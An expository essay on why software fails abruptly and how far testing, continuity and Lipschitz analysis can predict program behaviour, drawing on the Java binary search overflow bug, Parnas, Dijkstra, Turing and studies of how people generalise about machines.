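# Why complex software fails abruptly, and how far its behaviour can be predicted in advance

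## What it means for software to fail abruptly

A software failure occurs when a running program does not do what it should, for example, when a payroll system prints the wrong sum, a phone freezes, or a control program opens a valve that should have stayed shut. Such failures have a reputation for being abrupt. A bridge under a growing load usually sags and cracks before it gives way, but a program may produce correct results for years and then produce a wrong one, or stop, on an input that looks much like all the others. Since at least the 1970s, computer scientists, reliability engineers and philosophers have argued over why this happens, how common it is, and how much anyone can find out about a program before using it.

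### The basic terms

A program is a list of instructions that a computer executes one after another. While the program runs, the computer stores values, and all the values stored at one moment make up its state. In a cash machine, the state includes the card number, the digits the customer has typed so far and the balance the bank has sent. Anything that arrives from outside is input, and the current state and the next input together determine what the machine does next. A digital computer is by design a discrete system, which means it moves from one separate state to another with nothing in between.

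Much of a program's behaviour depends on branches, which are instructions that choose between two paths through the code according to a condition. For example, a banking program might refuse a withdrawal if it is larger than the customer's balance and otherwise pay it out. With a balance of $100, requests for $100 and $101 run different code, so a tester who has seen one work has learned very little about the other.

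Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out the standard vocabulary for what goes wrong in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure is the event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. A fault is the cause of a failure, such as a mistaken line of code. A fault can produce an error, which is a part of the system's state that is wrong and may lead to a failure. A fault can lie dormant as long as no input activates it. An error can also be masked, meaning that it disappears before it reaches the output because the program overwrites the wrong value or never uses it.

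Nobody can call a behaviour wrong without a standard to hold it against. A specification is a precise statement of what a program has to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* takes from the philosopher Raymond Turner the idea that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over the thing it specifies. When a scientist's model disagrees with nature, the scientist revises the model; when a program disagrees with its specification, programmers revise the program. (This is an idealisation, as Turner admits. People revise specifications too, when they turn out to be impossible, or too expensive, or not what the customer meant.)

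The two broad ways to check a program against its specification are testing and formal verification. Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the right ones, which are determined by what is called an oracle. Formal verification means proving mathematically, without running the program, that it or a model of it meets the specification on every input the specification covers. A computer usually checks the proof. Tests can only sample the possible inputs. Bertrand Meyer's *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* gives the example of a program that only multiplies two 32-bit integers, which has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take more than 580 years.

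Some inputs matter more than others, though. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) define a program's operational profile as the list of its inputs and how often each occurs in use. A fault does no harm if the only inputs that would activate it never occur. Testers who draw test cases in proportion to the profile can estimate how often users will encounter a failure, even without knowing where the remaining faults are, but the estimate is valid only for that profile.

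### A stack of descriptions

Programmers work with descriptions that leave out detail, such as the movement of electrons in a cash machine, and they stack these descriptions on top of one another. This is roughly what computer scientists mean by abstraction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the stack, the top level is an intention, such as wanting a phone to block nuisance calls. Below that is a specification (keep a list of call-centre numbers and compare each incoming call against it), then an algorithm (a step-by-step procedure), and then source code in a language that trained people can read, such as Java. Another program translates the source code into machine instructions, which are elementary operations on strings of ones and zeros. At the bottom, a physical device carries out these instructions as patterns of voltage. Each level determines what counts as correct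 for the level below it.

The arrangement works as long as some lower level handles every detail that a higher level leaves out. If no level handles a detail, there is an abstraction gap, a difference between a description of a system and what the physical machine, or the world around it, does.

An account of software failure has to include the world, because programs act on it. On 5 October 1960 the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland signalled a large Soviet attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar. The people who assessed the alarm did not believe it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argues that a proof of correctness would not have helped. Such a proof compares a program with its specification, and the designers would have based both on the same model of the sky, which left out the moon's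 radar echo. Smith prefers to call the result "relative consistency" rather than correctness.

A specification can also fail to express the intention behind it. Smith imagines a program for factoring a number C, specified to produce A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, and the proof that it meets the specification is sound. If someone then adds the condition that neither factor may be 1, a new version might return −1 and −14.

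### The binary search bug

The best-known gap in the middle of the stack involves binary search, an algorithm that most programming students learn in their first year. It finds an entry in a sorted list much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. It checks the middle entry, determines whether the target comes earlier or later, discards the wrong half and repeats. Searching a list of a billion entries takes about thirty steps. The program uses two numbers, *low* and *high*, to mark the ends of the section still being searched, and at each step it computes the midpoint as (*low* + *high*) / 2.

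Joshua Bloch's *Extra, Extra* (2006), a post on Google's research blog, pointed out that this line is wrong. Java's standard whole numbers occupy 32 binary digits, which allows 4,294,967,296 values, from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. When a sum exceeds the maximum, it wraps round to the negative end of the range, which has the effect of subtracting 4,294,967,296. If a program is searching a very long list between entries 1.2 billion and 1.3 billion, the true sum is 2.5 billion, but the machine gets 2,500,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,794,967,296. Half of that is −897,483,648, which can't be the number of an entry in the list.

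Both ends of the range fit into 32 bits, and so does the midpoint. Only the sum of the two ends, an intermediate value used to find the midpoint, is too big. As Meyer remarks, there is "no conceptual justification for the overflow". Computing *low* + (*high* − *low*) / 2 instead gives the same answer in ordinary arithmetic and avoids the overflow.

A search through a whole list goes wrong somewhat earlier than the round figures above suggest. The bug database of OpenJDK (2004), the open-source version of Java, holds a report of 11 May 2004 about a list of 1.1 billion entries, all of them 0 except the last, which is 1. The search for the 1 should have returned position 1,099,999,999 (Java counts from 0). It stopped with a complaint about position −1,064,671,149. The steps are easy to reconstruct, with *high* staying at 1,099,999,999 throughout:

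| Step | *low* | True sum | Midpoint the program computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,099,999,999 | 549,999,999 |
| 2 | 550,000,000 | 1,649,999,999 | 824,999,999 |
| 3 | 825,000,000 | 1,924,999,999 | 962,499,999 |
| 4 | 962,500,000 | 2,062,499,999 | 1,031,249,999 |
| 5 | 1,031,250,000 | 2,131,249,999 | 1,065,624,999 |
| 6 | 1,065,625,000 | 2,165,624,999 | −1,064,671,149 |

Five correct midpoints, then one that is off by more than two billion.

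By Bloch's account, the bug sat in Java's own library, in code he had written, for "nine years or so" before it broke someone's program. It went unnoticed for two decades in *Programming Pearls*, a much-admired 1986 textbook by Jon Bentley. Bloch also speaks of half a century, presumably because the first published binary search dates from 1946. Throughout, the code worked correctly on every list of up to about a billion entries, and longer lists were inconceivable in the 1980s. By 2006 they were common at Google, and this change in the operational profile made a harmless fault harmful without any change to the code.

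Bentley had both tested the program and proved it correct. The proof assumed that the line always sets the midpoint to the average of the two ends, which can fail on a machine because its integers have a limited range. Bentley was partly aware of this. Meyer points to a passage in the original 1983 article where Bentley concedes that the proof is "still unfinished by some standards" and names "word overflow" among the things it does not rule out.

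Testing did no better. Meyer presents five plausible but wrong versions of binary search. Four fail on lists of one or two entries, so almost any tester would catch them within minutes. The fifth contains only the overflow, and catching it takes a gigantic list. Even now that the bug is well known, it is awkward to test for. Java's developers keep a test, *Big.java*, in case the bug returns, but Buchholz (2006) notes in it that a proper version "requires too much memory". Unless someone asks for the full run, the test uses lists of 1,071 entries, on which the old, faulty line would pass.

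The fix that Bloch's post recommended for C was also faulty, because it relied on behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined. Bloch amended the post in February 2008 after Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, pointed this out.

### Three claims in one

People who say that software fails discretely tend to conflate three claims: that a tiny change can have a large effect, that there is no middle ground between working and failing, and that failure comes without warning. Binary search supports these claims unequally, although it looks like a clear example of all three.

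The search example supports sensitivity best. In a list of 1,073,741,824 entries, the largest sum the search can compute is 2,147,483,646, one below the maximum, so it never overflows. If the list has one more entry, the program fails when it searches for the last one. Musa and Ackerman make the general point that a run that works and a run that fails may differ by only one input bit among thousands. Ten years earlier, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had named "the absence of continuity" in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* as one of the things that make program proofs hard to justify. Edsger Dijkstra and David Parnas each built a larger argument on the same observation.

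One example is enough to show that a tiny change can have a large effect, but even many examples don't show that it usually does. Binary search still works when a list grows from a million entries to a million and one, and the same is true at nearly every other length. Researchers have to measure how often small disturbances matter and how often masking absorbs them.

There is a middle ground between working and failing only when one looks at many searches, since a single search either returns the right answer or does not. For a user who looks up all positions equally often, the share of searches that fail rises in steps as the list grows. With one entry over the limit, only searches for the last position fail. In the list of 1.1 billion entries, searches fail for the top thirty-second of positions, about 3 per cent of them. At 1.3 billion entries a quarter of searches fail, and just above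 1.43 billion half do.

Large systems are often designed to keep working in part when something goes wrong. Avižienis and colleagues describe partial failure, in which a system loses some of its functions but continues in a degraded mode with slow, limited or emergency service. Engineers call it graceful degradation when performance declines gradually like this under damage, overload or odd input. They often work hard to achieve it, but they do not always want it. In Java the negative midpoint stops the search with an error message, whereas in C, Bloch notes, the same mistake has unpredictable results, and the program may read whatever is at the wrong place in memory and continue. Continuing is arguably worse than stopping in this case, and designers of critical systems sometimes specify that a component must halt rather than output wrong values.

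A warning can come before a failure or when it happens. Avižienis and colleagues call failures signalled if the system reports them when they happen, and unsignalled if it doesn't. Java's error message was a signal, but it came too late to prevent anything. The program's answers gave no earlier sign, but anyone watching the sums would have seen them climb from 1.10 billion to 1.65, 1.92, 2.06 and 2.13 billion, towards a limit of 2.147 billion that was known in advance. Nobody was watching the sums, and with lists of ordinary size there was little reason to, so the lack of warning in this case was at least partly a result of where people looked.

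Some faults produce warning signs before they cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues describe "software aging", in which a program slowly accumulates damage to its state, for example by failing to release memory it no longer needs. The program may slow down long before it stops, and operators can prevent the failure by restarting it. Other faults, which they call elusive, are activated only by a rare combination of internal state and outside requests. They judge that most of the faults left in large and complex software are elusive, though they offer no count. If they are right, software normally fails without warning.

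Evidence that settles one of these claims may leave the others open. Flipping single bits in a running program and counting how often the output changes measures sensitivity, but it doesn't show whether an operator could have foreseen a failure. Outage records are better evidence about warning and middle ground, because they often describe the hours before a service went down. They are poor evidence about sensitivity, because people don't report disturbances that had no effect.

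## The argument from continuity

In June 1985 David Parnas resigned from a panel that advised the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. Parnas had worked for more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft, and he did not believe anyone could make the plan's software trustworthy. The eight short essays he sent with his resignation appeared together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. In the first, he uses an argument from continuity to explain why software is less reliable than other engineering products.

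### Three types of product

Parnas divides engineering products into analog, discrete and hybrid systems. The components of an analog system can settle into infinitely many states within a broad operating range, and continuous functions describe their behaviour. The components of a discrete system have a finite number of stable states, and designers make sure that whatever happens between those states doesn't matter. Hybrid systems mix the two, as in an electrical circuit with diodes, where each diode has a few operating states and behaves continuously within each.

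Engineers have a way of gaining confidence in each type of system. In a continuous system, Parnas writes, small changes in input always cause correspondingly small changes in output, so the system "can contain no hidden surprises". The engineer designs the components to stay within their normal operating range, tests that they do, and relies on mathematics for the rest. Discrete systems built before digital computers had so few states that engineers could test them all. For a hybrid system, they could list the discrete operating states and analyse the continuous behaviour within each.

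Digital computers have too many states to test individually, yet design errors in their hardware are uncommon. Parnas's explanation is that manufacturers build computers from many copies of circuits small enough to test exhaustively. A memory of a million identical two-state cells has 2^1,000,000 states, but an engineer who understands one cell and how the cells connect understands most of how the memory works. The design errors that do occur are usually in the parts that don't repeat.

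Software lacks the repetition found in hardware, since programmers seldom have a good reason to write the same thing many times. It has many more states than the non-repetitive parts of the hardware, and the functions that describe it are not continuous. Parnas concludes that the difference is fundamental and will not disappear with better technology.

Parnas considered two remedies. Programmers can divide software into small modules and analyse each one completely, but the modules still interact in unexpected ways. They can also replace continuous mathematics with logic, which can describe abrupt changes. Parnas thought the resulting formulas were often harder to understand than the program itself. He was judging the methods of 1985, and later proof projects have tested that judgement.

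I think the argument is right about hardware and modules, but "no hidden surprises" claims too much.

 

A function is continuous if the change in its output can be kept as small as desired by making the change in its input small enough. How small the input change must be can vary greatly from point to point. A continuous function can climb from zero to a million and back between two neighbouring test points. Engineers who infer from two tests how a system behaves between them are therefore assuming more than continuity.

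### Two nails and a single bit

Three years later, Edsger Dijkstra argued in the manuscript *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (EWD1036, 1988) that everyday experience leaves people badly prepared for software. He called the computer the first large-scale digital device. Nearly everything else people handle is analogue. Pressing a pencil a little harder makes the line a little thicker, and a violinist whose finger is slightly out of place plays slightly out of tune. The typewriter is one of the few exceptions, because Q and W are neighbouring keys but no stroke produces a mixture of the two.

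Someone who wants to know whether a hammer suits a range of nails tries it on the largest and the smallest. If both go in well, nobody bothers with the sizes in between. Dijkstra remarks that behaviour of this kind is often monotonic as well as continuous, meaning that it only ever rises or only ever falls as the nails get bigger. Monotonicity is what makes two tests enough. If the result moves in one direction only, every result in between lies between the two at the ends, even if there are jumps along the way. (The hammer method would in fact have exposed the binary search bug, if anyone had been able to try the longest list that Java allows.)

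Programs come with no such guarantee. Dijkstra writes that changing a single bit can have "the most drastic consequences", a claim that experimenters have since tested by flipping bits in running programs. He adds that redundancy and error correction do not essentially change this, but gives no reason. He also holds that there is no meaningful metric in computing (a rule that assigns a distance to every pair of things) under which small changes have small effects, "and there never will be".

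### How continuity licenses testing

What testers need is a limit on how steeply the output can change. A function *f* has Lipschitz constant *K* if, for any two inputs *x* and *y*,

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *K* · |*x* − *y*|.

Suppose a tester runs a program on inputs spaced *h* apart. Any untested input between them lies at most *h*/2 from the nearest tested one, so their outputs differ by at most *Kh*/2. For example, suppose a greenhouse controller sets the heating according to the outdoor temperature, and its output never changes by more than 50 watts per degree. With tests every 4 degrees, the output at any temperature between tests is within 100 watts of the output at the nearest tested temperature. If the wiring can carry 3,000 watts and no tested output exceeded 2,900, the controller won't overload the wiring at any temperature in the tested range.

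The same reasoning applies to correctness. If the right answer also changes by at most *K′* per unit of input, the program's error changes by at most *K* + *K′* per unit. A program that gave exactly the right answer at every test is then wrong by at most (*K* + *K′*)*h*/2 between tests.

Without a *K*, the tests don't constrain the program's output at the points between them. A program that passes could be changed to give any output at an untested input, and it would still pass the same tests. Requiring continuity doesn't help, because the change can be a narrow spike with steep but unbroken sides.

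In his 2002 talk *Continuity in Software Systems*, the software testing researcher Dick Hamlet draws the same conclusion from the example of a lever. An engineer measures the stress at a few loads and relies on continuity to infer the stress at loads in between, but this requires "something like a Lipschitz condition", which serves as a safety factor.

When testers estimate reliability by drawing inputs at random from the operational profile, they can infer nothing about nearby inputs from a successful run, so they need a very large number of runs to establish a very low failure rate. If the program and its specification satisfy a Lipschitz condition, testers can extend each correct result to a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Hamlet suggests sampling evenly within each neighbourhood, and thinks the method might be practical even for extremely low failure rates. He lists this as an idea to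 explore and reports no trial of it.

He also calls a program failure continuous at a failing input if every input within some distance *b* fails too. If testers knew a minimum *b* for the whole program, tests less than 2*b* apart could not miss a failing region. The binary search bug has a wide failing region, but only among lists long enough to trigger it.

Hamlet notes that a tester can look for jumps without an oracle. In simple numerical programs, jumps can occur only where the program switches from one path to another, so the tester need only compare the outputs on either side of each switch. But he points out that people often want software precisely for discontinuous tasks that no other technology can handle, such as playing chess or translating programs.

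### Programs that turn out to be continuous

*Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) shows that a program with a branch can still be continuous, and that many textbook algorithms are continuous.

They first define distance. The distance between two numbers is their difference. The distance between two lists of the same length is the largest difference between corresponding items, and lists of different lengths are infinitely far apart. A program is continuous at an input if, for every tolerance ε on the output, there is some δ such that changing the input by less than δ changes the output by less than ε. It is *K*-Lipschitz if changing the input by ε changes the output by at most *K*ε. *K* may depend on the size of the input, such as the length of a list, but not on the values in it.

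Their rule is that a branch is continuous if both its paths are continuous and the two give the same result wherever a tiny change could flip the condition. The absolute value of *x* meets this rule because it is *x* on one side of zero and −*x* on the other, and these two continuous pieces agree at zero. One of the paper's examples is a program that returns *x*/2 if *x* is greater than 2 and −5*x* + 11 otherwise. Both formulas give 1 at *x* = 2, so the program is continuous. The steeper piece has a slope of −5, which makes the program 5-Lipschitz.

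That last step relies on a theorem from an earlier paper, *Proving Programs Robust* (2011), by Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues. If a program is continuous, and each path through it is *K*-Lipschitz, the whole program is *K*-Lipschitz. Both conditions are necessary. For example, a program that returns *x*² for positive *x* and *x* otherwise is continuous but has no Lipschitz constant, because *x*² gets steeper without limit.

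Sorting is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the sorted list changes by no more than the input does, even though a tiny change in one number can move it to a different place in the list. If the first two numbers in the list 3.0, 3.1, 7.0 change by 0.2, to 3.2 and 2.9, the sorted list becomes 2.9, 3.2, 7.0, and its first two entries have each changed by only 0.1. Bubble sort repeatedly compares two neighbours and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. As the numbers vary continuously, the result of a comparison can change only where the two are equal, and swapping equal numbers makes no difference.

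When a program finds the shortest path through a network, such as a road map, the distance it computes is Lipschitz but the route is not. If each of *N* road lengths changes by at most ε, the shortest distance between two places changes by at most *N*ε, so the distance is *N*-Lipschitz. But if one route is 10.0 km and another is 10.1 km, lengthening the first by just over 0.1 km makes the program recommend the second, which may have no road in common with it. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat different routes as infinitely far apart, so the route is not *K*-Lipschitz for any *K*.

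How much that matters depends on how the route is used. If every road length is off by at most ε and no route has more than *N* roads, the program misjudges any route by at most *N*ε, and the route it picks is at most 2*N*ε longer than the best one. Most drivers would never notice the extra distance, but the change of route might matter to a lorry driver who has checked the bridges on only one of the routes.

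In the knapsack problem, a program chooses among items, each with a cost and a value, to get the greatest total value within a budget. This greatest total is *N*-Lipschitz in the values of the *N* items but discontinuous in the budget. Suppose a fund has exactly $1,000,000 and two candidate projects, one worth 50 points that costs the full million and one worth 3 points that costs $10,000. If the budget falls by a cent, the greatest total drops from 50 points to 3. A correct program has to make this jump because it is part of the problem, just as the cash machine is working correctly when it pays out $100 and refuses $101.

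Chaudhuri and colleagues built their rules into a mostly automatic tool and tried it on 13 algorithms they already knew to be continuous. It proved 11 of them continuous, but missed two, including quicksort. Loops were the hardest to handle. In Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, a tiny change in the input can alter the order in which the loop handles tied places, so single rounds of the loop are not continuous. The researchers had to group the tied rounds together and show that each group is continuous.

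The tool found the best possible Lipschitz constant for 9 of the 11. For one shortest-path algorithm, Bellman–Ford, it could certify only *N*² instead of *N*, and for another, Floyd–Warshall, only a number exponential in *N*³. With 100 roads, a tester using *Kh*/2 for Bellman–Ford would have a *K* of 10,000 instead of 100, and would have to space tests a hundred times more closely for the same bound.

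The researchers picked algorithms that are continuous, so their results don't show how common continuity is. They concede that complete software systems are rarely continuous, and recommend their method for finding the modules that are. *Proving Programs Continuous*, a commentary printed with the 2012 paper in *Communications of the ACM*, makes the broader claim that testing works in practice because "programmers naturally strive toward continuity". That would explain why programs that have had little testing work as often as they do, but the commentary contains no measurements.

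The proofs also assume real numbers of infinite precision, which no computer has. *A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs* (2012) points out that, because of rounding, a program may be discontinuous and still correctly implement a Lipschitz function. Rounding errors are usually small, but overflow can cause much larger ones. The faulty line of binary search, (*low* + *high*) / 2, is continuous in real arithmetic, so an analysis that assumes real arithmetic would pass it. In Java, however, when the sum rises from 2,147,483,647 to 2,147,483,648, the computed midpoint goes from 1,073,741,823 to −1,073,741,824.

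### The choice of distance

Sorting seems to count against Dijkstra's claim about metrics, even though he was talking about a discrete world and Chaudhuri and colleagues used real numbers. They admit that continuity is trivial for whole numbers, because the only arbitrarily small change is no change. But Lipschitz constants are still meaningful there, and sorting whole numbers is also 1-Lipschitz.

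Lipschitz constants are informative only if they are small. Any program that turns one 32-bit whole number into another has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2³² − 1, because its outputs can differ by no more than that and two different inputs must differ by at least 1. A tester who tried every second input could infer from this constant only that the remaining outputs are 32-bit numbers.

The word "meaningful" in Dijkstra's claim also matters, because any program is 1-Lipschitz if the distance between two inputs is defined as the distance between their outputs. Calculating that distance requires the outputs the tester wants to predict. The distances used for sorting are not defined from the outputs. An engineer would choose them for a list of noisy measurements before knowing anything about the program.

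Machines that handle only letters provide a cleaner test. Henzinger, Otop and Samanta (2014), in *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers*, study simple machines that read one word and write another. They measure the distance between two words of equal length by counting the positions where they differ. One of their machines turns *aaaaa* into *aaaaa* but *baaaa* into *bbbbb*, so changing one letter changes the whole output, however long the word. Another turns *aaaaa* into *bbbbb* and *baaaa* into *abbbb*, and is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its outputs never differ in more positions than its inputs do. Under the same metric, small changes have small effects in one machine but not in the other, so Dijkstra's claim is false as a statement about all programs. Henzinger and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it is *K*-Lipschitz, although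 a fast one exists for some important classes, including machines that write exactly one letter for each letter they read.

Dijkstra's argument is stronger for single bits. If a high bit flips in the first entry of the sorted list 1, 2, 3, ..., 1,000, the 1 becomes a number above a billion. Sorting the list again sends that number to the end and moves every other entry up one place. No output entry changes by more than the input entry did, so sorting is still 1-Lipschitz when changes are measured by size. But it is about as sensitive as a program can be when they are measured by the number of entries affected, because one changed entry in the input changes all thousand in the output. Size is the natural measure for a noisy sensor, and the number of entries is for a corrupted memory cell or a typing error.

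Dijkstra was also talking about changes to the program itself, which the results on sorting don't cover. Changing one character in bubble sort, from > to <, makes it sort the list backwards.

Researchers are still looking for ways to measure distance that match what users care about. In *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the distance between properties of the data instead of between the raw data. One of their examples is a website that looks up a user by number. A visitor who types "3 OR 1 = 1" instead of "3" gets the entire table of users, because the database treats the added text as part of its instructions and the condition is then true for every user. The two inputs are fairly close if distance is measured by counting characters, but counting logical operators separates the attack from any legitimate input, since a number contains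 none. The framework extends the proof rules of Chaudhuri and colleagues, but someone still has to choose the property for each program.

### Surprises in the physical world

The contrast also depends on physical things being as well behaved as Parnas and Dijkstra suggest, and they often are not. A ruler squeezed from both ends stays straight and then suddenly bows. Caulkins (2004), in *What Makes Software Special*, mentions bolts, tyres and pressure vessels that fail without warning, at least if nobody inspects them carefully. Conversely, an overloaded computer may slow down noticeably before it freezes.

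Caulkins still thinks the generalisation holds. A car engine that starts at 10 and at 30 degrees Fahrenheit will almost certainly start at 20, but software that works on input sets 1 and 3 may fail on input set 2. Caulkins anticipates the objection that temperature is a real scale while the numbering of input sets is arbitrary, and replies that this supports the argument, because many of the inputs that matter to software don't lie on any scale. For a bolt or a ruler, the scale is load, and engineers can estimate the load at which its behaviour will suddenly change and keep well below it. Some software faults also depend on a scale, such as the length of the list in binary search, but programmers often don't know in advance which quantity to watch.

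Chaos is a more serious problem for Parnas's argument. In a chaotic system, small differences grow until they dominate. If a difference doubles at every step, it is about a trillion times larger after 40 steps. The whole process is still continuous, because each step is, but its Lipschitz constant is 2⁴⁰, and no practical spacing of tests would make *Kh*/2 small. Caulkins calls software "worse than chaotic" because its output can jump, but this distinction makes little practical difference to a tester who can't measure inputs to one part in a trillion.

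Decades earlier, Alan Turing had drawn nearly the opposite contrast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He called discrete systems "discrete-state machines". Strictly speaking, he said, there are none, because "everything really moves continuously", but it is often useful to treat a machine as if it were one. He argued that in the physical universe, shifting a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later, but that this cannot happen in a discrete-state machine. Even with real machines, he held, reasonably accurate knowledge of the current state gives reasonably accurate knowledge of the state any number of steps later.

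His example is a wheel that clicks through a third of a turn every second. An observer who misjudges its angle by one degree still knows which position it is in, because the wheel can rest in only three. Digital circuits work similarly. A voltage that is slightly too low still counts as a 1, and the next component passes it on at full strength.

Turing and Dijkstra describe differences of different sizes. Turing's differences are too small to change the machine's state, and the machine removes them. Dijkstra's smallest difference is one bit, which changes the state, and nothing in the design of a digital machine limits what follows. Turing's kind of prediction therefore requires knowing every bit that matters. He put the storage of the Manchester computer of his day at about 165,000 bits. Someone who knows every bit that matters can run a copy and see exactly what the original will do. A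 weather simulation started twice from the same numbers on the same machine can give the same forecast to the last digit, which no real atmosphere would do. If one starting number differs in its last digit, the two forecasts may have little in common after a few simulated weeks.

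## Studies of what people expect machines to do

Part of Dijkstra's argument is that people learn from using things like hammers and pencils to expect small changes to have small effects, and so trust a program after too few tests. This assumes both that people expect this of physical things and that they carry the expectation over to software. Psychologists have good evidence for the first assumption and very little for the second.

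### Guessing between and beyond known points

In a function-learning experiment, people see a series of pairs of quantities and learn to predict the second from the first. In *Extrapolation* (DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel, 1997), 108 students at Purdue University learned how strongly an invented substance aroused people at different doses. A bar on the screen showed the dose, on a scale from 0 to 100. The students filled in a second bar to predict the arousal, on a scale from 0 to 250, and then saw the right answer. They did this 200 times with doses between 30 and 70, then predicted the effects of new doses from across the whole scale without feedback.

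The right answers followed a rising straight line for some students, a curve that gradually levelled off for others, and a hump for the rest. Their guesses for doses between the ones they knew were off by 3.2 units on average, not much worse than the 2.4 units at the end of training. Practising on 50 different doses instead of 8 made no reliable difference, because the curves were smooth enough to learn from 8.

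The students did worse outside the training range. The hump followed the formula 210 − (*x* − 50)²/12, which gives 210 at a dose of 50, about 177 at 30 and 70, and only about 2 at 0 and 100. Of the 36 students who learned it, 29 continued the curve downwards on both sides, but not steeply enough. Their guesses averaged 63 at the lowest dose and 81 at the highest. A straight line continuing the hump's slope from 30 or 70 would reach 77 there. Five of the other students continued the curve only on the low side, and two repeated answers they had already learned.

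DeLosh and colleagues compared four models of what the students were doing. In the best-fitting model, a learner remembers individual pairs, finds the remembered dose closest to the new one, and draws a straight line from there with a slope taken from the neighbouring pairs. The fit was not perfect. Students who had learned the straight line guessed too low at both ends.

In a later experiment, 288 students in Louisiana were arranged in 32 chains of nine. The first student in each chain saw 50 pairs of bar lengths that followed a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or no pattern. Each later student learned from the previous student's test answers. In 28 chains, the answers settled on a rising straight line within a few students, whatever the first student had seen. Three chains settled on a falling line, and one had not settled by the end.

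Under some assumptions about how people learn, the end of such a chain reflects the learners' own leanings. Suppose every learner starts with the same prior, a probability *p*(*h*) for each hypothesis *h* about the relationship, updates it by Bayes's rule after seeing data *d*, and then picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities. If one learner's hypothesis is a draw from the prior, the answers passed on have overall probability *p*(*d*) = Σₕ *p*(*d*|*h*)*p*(*h*). The next learner picks *h* with probability Σ_d *p*(*h*|*d*)*p*(*d*) = Σ_d *p*(*d*|*h*)*p*(*h*) = *p*(*h*), which is the prior again. Under fairly general conditions, a chain converges to the prior from any starting point, so the original data stop mattering. Real students may not update or choose this way, in which case the result reflects more than their prior.

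The chains that began with random pairs are the most relevant to software, because their true relationship jumped everywhere and the students smoothed out the jumps. But each student saw each of the 50 pairs only once, and a straight line is a reasonable guess for someone who can't remember 50 unrelated numbers.

What people think they are predicting may also matter. The dissertation *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning* reports that people fell back on prior knowledge when they extrapolated, even after learning the training function very well. But DeLosh and colleagues once changed their cover story from a drug and arousal to a plant hormone and height, and got nearly the same results from 24 more students. Neither they nor the experimenters in Louisiana asked anyone to predict the output of a program.

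Expectations about physical continuity start early. Developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke and Renée Baillargeon infer what infants expect from how long they look at an event. In a well-known 1980s experiment, five-month-olds looked longer when a tilting screen seemed to pass through a box behind it than when the box stopped it. Other experiments suggest that infants expect a moving object to follow an unbroken path. Some psychologists doubt that looking times reveal expectations. Even if they do, this is continuity in time, whereas Dijkstra's argument needs continuity between cause and effect, meaning that a small change in one produces a small change in the other. A child can be sure that a ball won't jump from one place to another and still know that a light switch is either on or off.

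### A mind in the machine

In *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, Pea (1986) describes three classes of error that beginners make in many programming languages and at every age from primary school to college. He suggests that all three come from a "superbug", the assumption that a hidden mind somewhere in the programming language interprets what it reads.

An example reached a mailing list for educators through Yamaplos (2012), in *Why Is programming an unnatural activity?*, a message that quotes Steve Thomas's summary of Pea's work. A program first checks whether a number called *Size* is 10 and, if it is, prints "Hello". Only then does it count *Size* upwards, printing each value. By Thomas's account, 8 of 15 high-school students in their second year of programming expected "Hello" to appear after the 10. A computer has finished with the check by then and doesn't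 go back to it. (Thomas gives the program in Python, where this loop would stop at 9, so the students must have seen a slightly different one.)

The students read the check as a standing instruction, the way a person would understand "if the post comes, let me know". Pea calls this a parallelism bug, because the students treat several lines of the program as active at once. In an intentionality bug, the beginner believes that the program has goals and can foresee what will happen elsewhere in its own code. In an egocentrism bug, the beginner thinks the code contains more of what they meant than they wrote. People learn these expectations from talking to other people.

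Another common belief is that a program can be partly correct. In *So my program doesn't run!* (Kolikant and Mussai, 2008), 159 students judged correct and faulty algorithms. They rarely called an algorithm incorrect, and considered it "partially correct" if some of its operations were right. By that standard, a binary search with one bad line would be mostly correct. The paper attributes this view to school, where teachers add up marks for separate parts of a program, so it may not reflect an expectation that software fails gradually.

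People can have trouble with programs even when their picture of the machine is roughly right. When researchers gave 164 high-school students three small tasks on loops, most had a workable idea of how the computer executes a loop, but they struggled with the conditions that end a loop and with loops inside other loops.

### From one answer to the next

Language models, programs that produce text in reply to text, make it harder to dismiss the belief in a hidden mind inside the computer as a beginner's error, because they do interpret what people write. People judge these models from a handful of answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use to do so the human generalisation function. It takes a question, the model's answer and a second question, and gives a person's belief that the model will answer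 the second question correctly.

To measure how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another, researchers asked people online how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, which included law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Most people didn't revise their estimate when the pairs of questions were chosen at random, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs that were likely to change someone's mind.

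The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on most of these judgements to predict when people's beliefs would change. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. By its estimates, a wrong answer changes beliefs 46 per cent of the time and a right answer 32 per cent. One respondent's explanation was that the model being judged "had a problem with an easy question".

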